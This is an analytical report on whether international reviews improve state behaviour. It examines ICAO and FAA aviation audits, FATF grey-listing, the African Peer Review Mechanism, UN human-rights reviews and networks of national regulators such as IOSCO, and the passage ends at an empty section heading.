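States that follow ICAO's standards more closely have fewer aviation deaths. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization*, found this regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, found a similar relationship, but fatality rates also varied with GDP and population. A capable government is likely both to do well in audits and to have safe airports, so the correlation doesn't show that audits save lives, and it is even weaker evidence that penalties do.

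Fatal accidents have become rarer since ICAO's audits began, but flying also changed in many other ways. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, credit better engines, flight simulators, weather forecasts and accident investigations, among other things. Devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground have almost eliminated one type of crash among the aircraft that carry them. Oster and colleagues also found that many airlines with fatal accidents publish too little data to calculate a reliable fatality rate, so the effect of audits is harder to study in many of the states where they might matter most.

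### Who bears the cost?

Public lists can harm countries that are not on them. When FATF published its first list in June 2000, some news outlets named the Dominican Republic instead of Dominica, according to *Blacklisting*, an article on reactions to the list.

A more serious complaint is that powerful states punish weak ones for faults they tolerate at home. FATF's first list gives this some support, since FATF's members chose whom to examine and listed only outsiders. The current rules give members less discretion. Under the rules in force in 2023, a country went to further review if, for example, it had low ratings on at least six of 11 measures of effectiveness. FATF has also listed members, including South Africa. But none of the 18 jurisdictions now on the grey list is a member, even though Findley and colleagues found that firms in leading financial centres were among the readiest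 to sell untraceable shell companies.

The FAA has given low aviation ratings to friendly countries as well as weak ones. Israel was in Category 2 in December 2010, alongside Haiti, Bangladesh and Nauru, and the FAA downgraded India in 2014. This counts against the charge that Washington spares its allies. The power is still one-sided, because a small country that found fault with American oversight could not do comparable damage by restricting American airlines.

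Sanctions may also penalize poorer governments for problems they can't fix quickly. Maslen cites a lack of technical capacity, a lack of money for training and the widespread use of cash as reasons Senegal struggled to leave the grey list. A sanction gives a government more reason to act but doesn't provide the trained staff it needs. The FAA offers technical assistance to countries that fail its assessments, and in 2022 it changed its policy to work more closely with foreign regulators before and after them.

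Sanctions can encourage ceremonial compliance too, because a government that fears a penalty has more reason to prepare for the test than to expose its problems. Barbagallo said that the FAA gives countries "the questions and the answers". He defended this by saying that they must prove they have applied the standards for a long time, which is harder to do for show than passing a new law.

### Would reputation have been enough?

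Supporters of sanctions reply that concern for reputation changes the behaviour only of governments that were already willing to act. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, argued that diplomacy "seems inadequate when the lives of airline passengers are at stake".

But sanctions also depend on a state's willingness to change. Barbagallo, who credited the American program's success to its sanctions, also said that "without political will, nothing else is going to work". A penalty can create some of that will by giving airlines or banks a reason to lobby their government. It has less effect in a state like Haiti, which failed the American assessment and is still on FATF's grey list.

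Penalties probably work best at getting states to pass laws and meet deadlines, because these are easy to check and usually within a minister's control. ICAO can confirm that a state has adopted a regulation by reading the documents, but it generally has to send a team to find out whether inspectors ground unsafe aircraft. The minister who signed the regulation may also have little control over those inspectors.

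The best evidence that any of these reviews reduced the underlying problem comes from the OECD bribery group, which has no formal sanctions. There is no comparable evidence that FATF's lists have reduced money laundering. This counts against the assumption that a review achieves little unless it is backed by sanctions. It doesn't prove that reputation works better, because bribery is easier to measure than laundering and American prosecutors backed the OECD group for most of its history.

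## What happens when African governments review each other?

The African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) examines how a whole country is run, from its elections and courts to its companies and schools. This is a far broader scope than that of reviews of aviation safety or bribery, and the APRM cannot impose sanctions. It grew out of development plans that the presidents of South Africa, Nigeria, Algeria and Senegal drew up around 2000, and it began work in 2003. According to Gruzd (2014), in *The African Peer Review Mechanism*, it is the only place where national leaders meet regularly to discuss how each of them governs.

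African Union members join the African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) voluntarily. In its strategic plan for 2025 to 2028, APRM (2025) counted 44 members, of which 26 had completed a first review and five a second. Twelve countries had also completed reviews of particular subjects. Somalia became the 45th member in February 2026, according to Horseed Media's *Somalia joins African Peer Review Mechanism* (2026).

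Eighteen of the 44 members had not completed a review, so membership is weak evidence that a government is willing to face criticism. First reviews have also become rarer. Gruzd counted 17 by the end of 2013, which leaves only nine for the following eleven years.

### From public meetings to a closed room

A review starts with a self-assessment. The government sets up a national body, which answers a standard questionnaire using research, surveys and public consultation. Experts from other African countries then visit to check the answers with ministers, businesses and civic groups. A panel of eminent persons, made up of respected Africans, oversees the reviews, and one of its members leads the visit. The panel's report contains recommendations, and a national programme of action sets out how the government will respond to them.

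Other governments take part only near the end, when heads of state discuss the report in private, usually around an African Union summit. Until then, the process is closer to external monitoring than to peer review. Publication can take another six months after the discussion.

Ghana was the first country to go through the whole process, and other African leaders discussed its report in January 2006. Researchers from the German Development Institute visited about a year later. Grimm, Nawrath and colleagues (2009), in *The African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) as a tool to improve governance*, praised the self-assessment. A small council drawn mostly from civil society had supervised it, and outside research teams had collected the evidence while the government stayed in the background. The report covered corruption in detail but neglected farming and informal work, on which many Ghanaians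 depend, because the standard questionnaire neglected them too.

The later stages were less open. Civic groups had no part in them, and the long wait for publication encouraged rumours about the report's contents. Grimm and colleagues found that the heads of state had a "club mentality" and preferred to apply pressure in private.

In early 2007 they found little evidence that campaigners were using the report or that the government was consulting it. A year is too short for major reforms but long enough for people to start quoting a report. Ghana was also a favourable case, with a stable democracy and an unusually independent self-assessment. Its parliament decided only in July 2008 to hold regular debates on progress.

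### Two warnings that came true

Kenya's first review dates from 2006. According to *Third Time's a Charm* (Bosman and Clifford, 2021), the reviewers pointed to a history of election violence and called such violence "predictable", and therefore preventable. After the disputed presidential election of December 2007, two months of violence killed more than 1,000 people.

Heads of state discussed South Africa's review in July 2007. The reviewers had warned that xenophobia against other Africans was growing and should be "nipped in the bud". The government replied in its written comments that this was untrue. In May 2008, mobs attacked foreigners in several cities, and more than 60 people died.

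These warnings were impressive, but a report that lists dozens of problems is likely to include some that later get worse, and people remember those. The Kenyan warning probably contained little that politicians did not already know. In November 2005, before the review was finished, a referendum on a new constitution had split the country largely along ethnic lines.

The two governments had different reasons for not acting. South Africa's denied that the problem existed. In Kenya, the reviewers recommended a high-level group to resolve the constitutional crisis in a way both sides could accept. But President Mwai Kibaki's supporters and the opposition distrusted each other too much to agree on who should consult the public, and some opposition members set up their own teams. Kibaki was best placed to start the reform, but he also had the most to lose from it, because the constitution let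 the president dissolve parliament and choose senior judges.

The Kenyan report became more useful after the violence. Graça Machel, who had led the 2006 review for the panel, joined former UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan in mediating between the two sides. Bosman and Clifford say that many of the review's recommendations entered the mediation and later the 2010 constitution, which strengthened the courts and created 47 county governments. Kenyans had been trying to replace the old constitution since 1993, so the idea didn't come from the review. But the review may have given the mediators worked-out proposals when politicians suddenly needed them, much as the OECD's bribery reviewers had remedies ready when a scandal broke in Britain.

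Kenya's government was less receptive to the next report. An APRM mission carried out a special review in 2011 because of the violence, and the government had the report withdrawn, citing "inaccuracies and omissions".

### What Uganda did with its reviews

Uganda shows that a government can use a review in its planning while ignoring the review's most important criticism. For *A framework for Made in Africa Evaluation*, Kizito, Tshiyoyo and Mazenda spoke to 35 people involved in Uganda's two reviews. Twenty-four said the government had used the findings directly in its national development plan, seven said it had used them selectively, and four said it had not used them. One participant described the first review report as the main document given to the drafters of the 2010–2015 plan.

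These answers are probably too favourable. Nineteen of the 35 respondents had helped to run or oversee the reviews, as secretariat staff, council members, the national coordinator or the responsible minister. Another six worked for the planning authority, and their job was to put the recommendations into the plan.

Even this group thought the second review, in 2017, had less influence. Donors had paid for much of the first, and the wide consultation stopped when their money ran out. A council member complained that consultants now simply compiled what ministries reported about their own progress. Some politicians attacked the review's methods when its content was politically sensitive.

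Outsiders are much harsher than officials. In February 2026, activists from across the continent protested against Uganda's President Yoweri Museveni becoming chair of the forum of heads of state. African Promoters of Democracy (2026) went through the ten critical areas from Uganda's 2008 review and judged that five had got worse and none had improved. The activists wrote to discredit Museveni, and they give little credit even for the end of the war in the north. Still, their account and the officials' can both be largely true, because a recommendation can enter a development plan without anyone carrying it out.

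The activists have a strong case on presidential power. The first reviewers had criticized the 2005 removal of presidential term limits and saw signs of "mounting authoritarianism". When the second team arrived in November 2017, Uganda was debating whether to also remove the age limit for presidential candidates. The government's self-assessment did not mention the debate, although the visiting experts called it the most explosive issue in the country. Parliament removed the limit soon afterwards, and Museveni, who took power in 1986, is still president.

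### Why so little follows

Heads of state have the usual reason to go easy on each other, since their own countries will be reviewed too. Governments are also milder with their friends in UN reviews, but their recommendations there are public. African leaders discuss reviews in private, so the evidence of leniency is mostly indirect. The APRM's statute lists non-interference among its principles, alongside democracy and human rights. Gruzd, who admires the mechanism, thought in 2014 that leaders still needed to "apply peer pressure".

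Many leaders no longer attend. The strategic plan reports that fewer heads of state take part, and attributes this partly to virtual meetings. But when the forum met in person in Addis Ababa in February 2026, the outgoing chair, President Abdelmadjid Tebboune of Algeria, sent his prime minister (Radio Algérie, *President of the Republic*, 2026), and the incoming chair, Museveni, sent his vice-president (Matovu, *Museveni Calls for Action on Africa's Governance Constraints*, 2026). A prime minister standing in for a president is unlikely to rebuke the president of another country.

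Leniency is a good explanation for inaction on elections and term limits, but a poor one for failures in health care or education, which no president would mind a colleague raising. The national budget matters more in these areas. If the programme of action promises more judges but the finance ministry works from a different plan, nobody hires them. Gruzd found that governments needed to connect the programmes better with their budgets, and Kizito and colleagues heard the same complaint about Uganda's second review. But a better budget would not have preserved Uganda's term limits, because keeping them required no money.

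The mechanism is also short of money. Gruzd reported that African governments provided over 60 percent of the funds for its continental work, but the strategic plan describes members' contributions as low and the APRM as too dependent on donors. Donors did not pay for country reviews, and some withheld money because the APRM had not met their audit requirements. The lack of money helps explain why there are so few reviews and why Uganda's second was thinner than its first, but not why governments ignore the reviews they have already had.

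The loss of the founding presidents, which some observers also point to, may have hurt attendance at the forum, but it can't be the main reason for weak follow-up. Follow-up was already weak in Ghana while Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria and Thabo Mbeki of South Africa were in power, and Mbeki's own government rejected the warning about xenophobia. Obasanjo left office in 2007 and Mbeki in 2008. Grimm and colleagues counted only six published reports by the end of 2008, so most of the 17 reviews completed by 2013 came out after both had gone.

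A government that does nothing faces no penalty and no repeat evaluation like those the OECD bribery group can order. The APRM's original design called for a new review every three or four years, but Kenya's second report came out 11 years after its first, when Kibaki had already left office. The lack of a prompt follow-up review may therefore matter as much as the lack of a penalty.

Grimm and colleagues considered whether donors should pay for the programmes of action, because this funding would give governments a reason to take reviews seriously. They also noted that direct outside funding for the APRM's institutions could undermine its appeal as an African initiative.

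### Is the national debate worth more than the summit?

Defenders of the APRM often argue that its main benefit comes before any head of state reads the report. Gruzd credits the self-assessments with giving civic groups, businesses and journalists a chance to discuss subjects such as land, corruption and elections with their governments. The reports then give campaigners promises to quote and get leaders more used to open argument. On this view, the APRM works by strengthening people within each country, and leniency at the summit does limited damage.

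Ghana and Kenya partly support this. Ghana's self-assessment was open and critical, even though the discussion among leaders was not. Kenya's review included public hearings around the country, and its proposals were still in circulation when mediators needed them. A 2019 impact assessment by the APRM also reported more opportunity for citizens to take part in politics, but it relied on feedback from member states and others involved.

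The public debate around a review depends on who runs it. In Uganda, the president appoints the members of the national council, and participants told Kizito and colleagues that the second review mostly consulted elites, in English. *The African Peer Review Mechanism*, published by the anti-corruption research centre U4, lists limited participation by civil society as a major weakness in many countries. Even in Ghana, civic groups lacked the information and staff to hold the government to the report. A single round of public meetings may start a useful debate, but it seldom gives participants any power over the outcome.

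### Do second reviews check on the first?

Bosman and Clifford compared the first and second reports on Kenya, Mozambique and Uganda, the only countries that had two at the time. The second reports revisit concerns from the first, and they show a gap between changing the law and changing what officials do.

| Subject | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential power in Kenya | President could dissolve parliament at will | 2010 constitution removed this power |
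| Women in Kenya's National Assembly | 8.3% of seats | 23%, against a constitutional requirement of one-third |
| Corruption in Kenya | Reviewers ask for stronger anti-corruption bodies | New commission, but no significant impact |
| Corruption in Uganda | "Endemic" | Too deep-rooted for the measures tried so far |
| Women's rights in Uganda | African protocol on women's rights signed but not ratified | Ratified, with reservations on fertility and abortion |

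Kenya's new anti-corruption commission received 8,044 complaints in the financial year 2016/17. It investigated 3,735 and sent 143 to the public prosecutor, who approved 110. This is another example of ceremonial compliance, where a state adopts a reform formally but changes little in practice, although political threats and a lack of money also held the commission back.

The long gaps between reviews make it hard to tell what the first ones contributed. Much else happened in Kenya between 2006 and 2017, including the violence, the mediation and two elections. A shorter check on a few recommendations would be more informative than a new survey of the whole country a decade later. Tanzania is preparing for its second review, and the South African Institute of International Affairs is helping civic groups there write their own submission, according to its *APRM Popular Sensitisation Project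 in Tanzania*.

Museveni has promised to make carrying out recommendations a priority of his two years as chair. Uganda also pledged $1 million to the mechanism, according to NBC Namibia's *Uganda pledges US$1 Million to support APRM operations*. The Algerian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) and APS's *Chaib takes part in 41st session of APRM Focal Points Committee* report that officials from member states met by video in July and September 2026 to follow up on the February forum's decisions. That is different from checking whether Uganda or Kenya has done what its reviewers asked.

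The strategic plan also calls for every African Union state to join by 2028 and for new early warning reviews to help prevent conflict. But reviewers had already seen the danger in Kenya and South Africa, and nobody had to respond. A proposed Governance Support Programme would do more to address this lack of response, by helping governments pay for and carry out their programmes of action. It will need money that the APRM has struggled to raise, and it can help only governments that want the reforms.

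## When does an outside review strengthen reformers at home?

An outside review can strengthen domestic reformers when people in the country already disagree about a reform. By helping the side that already wanted to act, the review can change policy without changing anyone's opinion.

### How a report shifts the balance

Suppose a justice minister wants an independent body to inspect prisons. The interior minister objects, the finance ministry won't pay, and the bill is a few votes short. Foreign experts then visit, find that guards beat prisoners, and recommend an inspection body. The justice minister now has evidence that the interior ministry can't dismiss as a rival's invention, and support from people with no stake in the dispute. The government must also report its progress by a set date. Opponents who could previously block the bill without consequence now have to explain themselves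 to journalists, and some may drop their opposition to avoid that.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the classic account of how foreign and domestic politics interact, describes international negotiation as a two-level game in which a leader bargains both with foreign governments and with parties, ministries and interest groups at home. Domestic opposition limits what the leader can promise abroad, but a foreign demand can also make possible a policy that lacked enough support at home.

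Whether an outside review strengthens reformers depends on who gains from the policy. Dai argues in *Why Comply? The Domestic Constituency Mechanism* (2005) that a government's decision to comply reflects the affected groups' electoral influence and their knowledge of its conduct. These groups can learn what the government is doing from a review, though it can't give them more votes. Dai adds in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006) that democracy doesn't always favour compliance, because compliance helps some voters and hurts others. The political scientist Stephen Chaudoin argues in a working paper, discussed by the blog Duck of Minerva (2013), that the losers can organize too.

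Beth Simmons applied similar reasoning to human rights treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that treaties help people at home put an issue on the agenda, win court cases and organize. She expected the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor dictatorships, because people in stable democracies have less to gain and campaigners in dictatorships risk prison.

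An outside review can change the result when a domestic contest is close. Suppose a bill needs 51 of 100 votes and a critical report wins over six members. If the reformers had 46 votes, the bill passes because of the report. If they had 30, it still fails, and if they had 55, it would have passed anyway. The legal scholar Eric Posner, whom Lane discusses, objects that domestic pressure strong enough to make a government respect rights will do so without a treaty. That is right in many cases, but not when the reformers are a few votes short.

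### Torture and repeated reviews

The best statistical evidence that could support this theory concerns the UN Committee against Torture, an expert treaty body that questions governments about reports they write themselves. Campaigners can use its findings much as they would a peer review's. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, studied 154 parties to the torture convention between 1988 and 2014. They scored each country's record on torture and related abuses such as killings and disappearances. A score of 0 is the average across all countries and years, and 1 is one standard deviation better.

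Well-run states may both report more often and torture less. Creamer and Simmons therefore estimated how likely each state was to undergo review in each year, given its wealth, institutions, human rights record and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to states whose history of reviews was unlikely according to these estimates. In the simplest version of this method, a reviewed state that had a 20 percent chance of review counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2), and one with an 80 percent chance counts 1.25 times. After weighting, reviewed and unreviewed states should be similar in everything the researchers measured.

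One additional review was associated with a score about 0.235 higher two years later. Argentina's score rose by a similar amount, 0.267, between 2004 and 2005, while its president was purging the police and military leadership. The benefit seems to come from repeated reviews, because the effect of a single review, apart from a state's history of reviews, was barely distinguishable from zero.

Weighting, like matching, can't correct for unmeasured differences between states. Creamer and Simmons calculated that if reviewed states had a hidden advantage of a little over 0.1 on the same scale, less than half the estimated effect, the result would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the finding, though encouraging, is fairly fragile.

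It also doesn't show that domestic reformers produced the improvement. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) lists domestic mobilization as only one of four ways reporting could work, and officials may simply have learned from reporting. To find out whether reformers used the reviews, Creamer and Simmons looked at campaign groups, newspapers and legislatures.

Between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five alternative accounts for each government report, and in most years domestic groups sent more than international ones. Domestic groups wrote more where torture was common, but were reluctant to write about governments that tortured systematically. In 15 Latin American countries, the leading newspapers covered the committee more in the year of a review, and coverage continued afterwards. Venezuela's press had almost ignored the committee until the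 country's 2014 review, which led to 25 articles.

Legislators used the recommendations too. In 2004 the committee told Argentina to create a national body to inspect prisons and investigate torture, but little happened for eight years. A visit by a UN subcommittee in 2012 gave the bill's supporters a deadline, which the recommendation alone had not done. One senator urged colleagues to pass the bill quickly because the UN's representatives would be coming back, and Congress created the body that November.

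In May 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its definition of torture into line with the convention. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a law that September and cited the recommendation, but the bill never left the lower house. Ten left-wing deputies tried again in 2014, and a law passed in 2016. Legislators dropped an article that would have ruled out amnesties for torture and time limits on prosecuting it, because senators on the left and the right objected. The committee's support helped reformers pass the parts that could win a majority.

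Creamer and Simmons don't claim that the committee caused these laws. They chose Latin America because its elections, press and civic groups made mobilization plausible, and they didn't test whether abuse fell faster where newspapers or legislators paid more attention. The study therefore shows that reviews may reduce abuse and that reformers use them, but the idea that reviews reduce abuse by helping reformers is still an inference.

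### Do voters listen to outsiders?

The theory assumes that politicians can lose support by blocking a recommendation, which requires voters to care what outsiders think. *Diffusion through Democracy* (Linos 2011) tested whether they do, using survey experiments on family policy. American respondents who were told that the UN recommended a policy, or that other countries had adopted it, were substantially more favourable to it than those who were told neither. This is a demanding test because Americans have a reputation for ignoring foreign examples. *The Democratic Foundations of Policy Diffusion* (Linos 2013) extends the argument to health and employment laws.

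People in an experiment are sure to hear the message, but voters in real life may not. Linos points out that voters learn little about developments abroad, and what they do learn is mostly about large or nearby countries. News of a foreign policy can also turn people against it. In *What Do Voters Learn from Foreign News?*, Chiang, Kuo and colleagues showed people in Japan and Taiwan news about a trade agreement between South Korea and China. They argue that such news leads some people to want the same policy and others to reject it, depending on whether they see the foreign country as a peer.

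Strong fears can also outweigh outside advice. In early 2020 the World Health Organization recommended against travel bans, but almost every government imposed them. International approval probably helps most when voters have no firm opinion and the proposal doesn't frighten them.

### Why British reformers made little use of the UN's reviews

Lane searched British policy documents and parliamentary records from 2008 onwards and found little sign that reformers had used the Universal Periodic Review (UPR). Reformers in Britain should find it easy to use, because the country has a free press, experienced campaigners and a parliamentary committee on human rights.

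Lane found no ministerial statement or policy paper that cited the review as a reason for a domestic policy. Ministers mentioned the review 183 times in Parliament, but all but seven of those mentions concerned other countries' reviews. Lane suggests that the government may still treat human rights as something to promote in other countries. Documents can't show everything that influences a minister, but British policy papers do cite the UN's committee on children's rights, so this kind of search can detect influence.

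Britain received 737 recommendations in its first four reviews, and carrying out 155 of them would require Parliament's approval. Yet the UPR came up during the passage of only five bills. Britain's equality commission cited it to argue for an annual parliamentary review of the power to detain terrorism suspects for 14 days, and a campaign group cited it against stop-and-search powers at borders. Neither got the change it wanted. Opponents of a reform can also use a review. In 2018 a government spokesperson in the House of Lords argued against an amendment on children's rights by saying that the UPR already helped to ensure compliance.

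The human rights committee planned an inquiry into Britain's 2017 review, but a general election intervened. The committee first questioned a minister about the review process in April 2024, after campaigners brought the process to its attention. Lane thinks the earlier neglect was partly due to a lack of awareness.

In the review, Britain recommended in 2021 that Rwanda investigate alleged killings, disappearances and torture. When the British government later tried to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, the asylum seekers' lawyers quoted this recommendation in the Supreme Court as evidence that the country was unsafe. The court ruled against the government in 2023. The recommendation was probably not decisive, because the court had plenty of other evidence, but it was awkward for ministers to dispute their own government's criticism.

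Another UN body had much more influence on abortion law in Northern Ireland. In 2018 the committee on discrimination against women published an inquiry into the region's near-total ban. The next year, Parliament passed a law requiring the government to carry out the inquiry's recommendations, which it identified by paragraph number. The inquiry gave members of Parliament a ready text on a single subject, but it could not have supplied the large majority that voted for the law. It also helped that Northern Ireland's own assembly, which had resisted reform, was not sitting.

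### Officials who ask for criticism

Campaigners and opposition parties usually use a report after it comes out. Officials can act earlier by inviting a review or helping to shape its findings.

Putnam described a similar manoeuvre at the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, apparently under American pressure. Officials in the chancellor's office and the economics ministry already wanted a stimulus, but the finance ministry, the central bank and a coalition partner opposed it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let himself be pushed. This was a bargain between governments rather than a review, but it shows why a leader might welcome foreign pressure.

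Officials have many opportunities to do the same during a review, because they write the self-assessment, talk to the visiting experts and comment on the draft. For example, the head of a safety agency who wants 20 more inspectors can describe the shortage to the experts, who then recommend hiring more. The agency can present that recommendation to the finance ministry as an independent judgment. Japan's nuclear regulator may have gained this kind of support from the international review it invited before the country reformed its plant inspections.

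A recommendation that starts this way has a good chance of success because it fits the country's laws and somebody already has a plan to carry it out. But the reviewers have heard mainly from one side. The finance ministry may have had a better use for the money, and the agency has no reason to volunteer its own failures. If opponents discover who suggested the recommendation, they can dismiss it as the agency's own request.

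An outside review may cause a reform even when the idea came from inside the country. Suppose an agency that wants more inspectors gets the experts to recommend them in March, and the government hires them in September, which looks like foreign influence to outsiders. The report probably made the difference if the finance ministry had refused the agency's request for five years and agreed only after the review, but it made none if the ministry had approved the money before the experts arrived. Researchers therefore need the agency's earlier budget requests as well as the published recommendation. Nobody knows how often officials use reviews this way, because they have good reason to hide it.

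### What to check before the reviewers arrive

Lane also cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway's complaint that domestic explanations are hard to use for prediction. If a country reforms, one can always say afterwards that its reformers must have been strong. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the relevant conditions before the review starts.

| Condition | What to check beforehand | What happens without it |
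|---|---|---|
| Reformers with some authority | Whether a minister, agency or party has already proposed the change | Nobody takes up the recommendation |
| Opponents they could beat | The last vote or budget decision, and who can veto the reform | A hostile majority blocks it despite the report |
| People who would punish obstruction | Polls, election dates and the positions of organized groups | Opponents can block the reform at no cost |
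| Readers outside the government | Plans to publish in the national language and hold a parliamentary hearing | Only the officials involved know what the report contains |
| A return date | When the government must next account for its progress | Opponents can wait until interest fades |

A country may not need all five conditions. A well-organized group can take the place of an interested public, as industry groups worried about FATF's grey list did in the Philippines and Thailand. The contrast between Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors and Bulgaria's weaker institutions suggests that reformers with authority are harder to replace.

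Using a record of these conditions, researchers could compare countries that received similar recommendations. If countries reformed equally often after a review whether or not they had reformers in a position to act, strengthening domestic reformers would be a poor explanation of how reviews work.

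## How do rules spread through networks of national regulators?

National regulators are often among the reformers who can use an outside review. Many also work with foreign counterparts throughout the year in transnational regulatory networks, which are standing groups that share information and agree on standards without a treaty organization above them. Rules can spread through such a network even if nobody formally reviews its members.

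These networks often formed where governments had failed to agree on a treaty. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Verdier 2009) gives the example of competition law, where the first attempt at a global regime collapsed in the late 1940s. Antitrust authorities now cooperate through the International Competition Network, for instance by making their procedures for reviewing international mergers more similar.

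The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for banks, including how much capital they need to absorb losses. Its 45 members come from 28 jurisdictions with over 90 percent of the world's banking assets. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) sets standards for stock markets and is open to regulators everywhere. *Transnational networks and domestic agencies* (Van der Heijden, 2020) describes IOSCO as having a small staff and no real enforcement powers. Regulators meet in its working groups and at an annual conference, and those from emerging markets can attend its training programmes.

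### Can regulators govern by themselves?

Anne-Marie Slaughter argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that networks of national regulators could provide effective global governance without a world government. Regulators who meet regularly can come to share professional norms and then apply them at home. Kal Raustiala, another legal scholar, saw networks as a complement to treaties. He also noted that a common standard can become more useful as more regulators adopt it, which gives the others a reason to adopt it too.

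In a summary on Opinio Juris, *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), Verdier objected that regulators answer to governments, courts and industries at home, so they can't pursue the best global policy if it hurts those groups. A treaty negotiator might give way on banking in return for a concession on farm exports, but a bank regulator can't bargain over farm exports. When states disagree over who gains, networks therefore tend to weaken the standard or adopt the one that powerful states prefer.

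Enforcement is another problem. Suppose banks must hold $8 of capital for every $100 of loans. A regulator under pressure from its banks could decide that certain loans are safe and count only half their value, so that banks need only $4 of capital for every $100 of those loans. The rule itself is unchanged, but those banks can now lend more cheaply than their foreign rivals, and the rivals' regulators come under pressure to do the same.

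Verdier found a similar pattern in the history of the Basel Committee. Its first capital standard raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s, but banks gradually persuaded national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the committee could do little to stop this. Networks did better where interests converged, as when regulators in developed markets helped each other investigate securities fraud. Offshore financial centres had less reason to cooperate because lax rules attracted business, so powerful countries coerced them through bodies such as the OECD and FATF.

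David Zaring defended networks in Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He argued that states break treaties too, that large institutions such as the United Nations are often inactive because they have so many members, and that there is nothing wrong with an institution that mainly solves coordination problems. These points fairly answer the charge that networks are useless, but they largely accept Verdier's account of where networks fail. Zaring conceded that the Basel Committee and its counterparts had almost no response to the 2008 financial crisis, and that the G20, a group of governments, took the lead.

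### Passing a law and enforcing it

The debate between Verdier and Zaring relied on a few cases. In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) studied rules against insider trading (dealing in shares using confidential information) in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006.

Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful foreign regulators were more likely to adopt these rules. IOSCO members were more likely to enforce the rules once they had adopted them.

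A plausible explanation is that enforcing a rule requires skills that adopting it does not. A legislature can ban insider trading in a single vote, and a powerful foreign regulator can give it a reason to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, benefits from foreign laws that let its counterparts help with investigations, and a country that wants American investors has reason to please it. Enforcing the ban takes investigators who can recognize suspicious trades and obtain records from abroad, which they can learn to do through training and contact with experienced colleagues.

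If this is right, powerful partners act mainly by changing a government's incentives, while IOSCO works by helping regulators learn from each other's policies. The enforcement result stands out because many formal reviews, including the UN's aviation audits, have been associated with larger improvements in laws than in everyday practice. But countries that join IOSCO may already be more serious about policing their markets, and might have enforced the rules anyway.

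### Did regulators copy their partners?

IOSCO introduced a multilateral agreement on investigations in 2002, after the September 11 attacks raised fears that terrorists were using financial markets. Regulators that sign it promise to help each other obtain evidence, and some countries have to change their secrecy laws before their regulators can sign. Portugal's regulator signed in 2002 and Argentina's only in 2014. Van der Heijden and Schalk (2019), in *Network relationships and standard adoption*, tried to explain such differences among 104 securities regulators between 2002 and 2015.

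Van der Heijden and Schalk tested two explanations. The first is that regulators copy their partners, either because they learn from them or because they don't want to be left out. The second is that well-connected regulators use their position to push others into signing. To map the network, the researchers treated two regulators as partners if they had a bilateral cooperation agreement. There were 300 such agreements in 2002 and 663 in 2015.

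Two regulators with a bilateral agreement might sign the multilateral one at similar times even if neither copied the other. If they are from neighbouring countries, the second to sign may have followed the first. But both countries may also have growing stock markets with many foreign investors, which would give each regulator its own reason to sign both agreements.

Van der Heijden and Schalk dealt with this partly through timing, using the partners that had already signed to predict whether a regulator would sign later. They also modelled how regulators chose their partners. Their statistical model treats the network's history as a long series of small decisions in which a regulator may form a new partnership or sign the multilateral agreement. It estimates the strength of each influence by finding the values that best reproduce the real history. For example, regulators preferred partners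 with similar administrative traditions, and the model accounts for this when estimating the effect of copying.

The model also includes each regulator's total number of partners. If the need for foreign help alone explained when regulators signed, those with many partners should have signed early regardless of what those partners did. Before 2011, they showed no clear tendency to do so.

Another result makes copying more plausible. Up to 2007, two regulators that had both signed the multilateral agreement were less likely to form a new bilateral one, presumably because they no longer needed it. The clustering of signatories therefore did not result from their seeking each other out.

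Suppose a regulator has ten partners. If the number that have signed rises from two to five, the share rises by 30 percentage points. In the first period, the model's coefficient for this share was 2.117, so we can calculate the effect as:

e^(2.117 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9

The regulator would be almost twice as likely to sign at any given time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.3 times. The same calculation for the next period gives a larger effect:

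| Period | Regulators that had signed by the end | Effect of a 30-point rise in the share of partners that had signed | Pressure from IOSCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–07 | 43 of 104 | 1.9 times as likely to sign | Little |
| 2007–11 | 76 of 104 | 2.7 times as likely to sign | Members told to sign by 2010 |
| 2011–15 | 101 of 104 | No clear effect | Public watch list, then loss of committee seats and votes |

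IOSCO's 2010 deadline applied to all members, so it doesn't easily explain why those with more signatories among their partners signed sooner. Van der Heijden and Schalk suggest that uncertainty during the financial crisis made regulators pay more attention to their partners.

They attribute the lack of a clear effect after 2011 to IOSCO's formal pressure, which may have replaced peer influence. But by then nearly three-quarters of the regulators had signed, so most of the others probably had many signatories among their partners, and there was less variation to study. The harshest measures can't explain most of the late signatures, because fifteen regulators signed in 2012, before the watch list existed, and only ten signed in the next three years.

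Having well-connected partners made no detectable difference in the first two periods. Van der Heijden and Schalk conclude that peer influence mattered and power did not. The claim about power goes too far, because a regulator with many bilateral agreements is not necessarily powerful. Bach and Newman studied a different rule and did find a relationship with ties to powerful regulators. It is unclear whether regulators learned from their partners or worried about their own reputation, since both would produce the same pattern.

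Partners may still share circumstances that the model doesn't measure, such as advice from the same foreign consultants. A further test would be to check whether a regulator's future partners, with which it has no agreement yet, predict when it signs as well as its existing partners do. If so, similarity is a better explanation than copying.

The agreement was also an easy test of peer influence, because signing it costs a country's financial industry much less than higher capital requirements would. Peer influence may be weaker when a standard threatens profits. Still, the agreement was more than a formality, since regulators went on to make many requests for information under it.

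### The regulators at the centre of Europe's network

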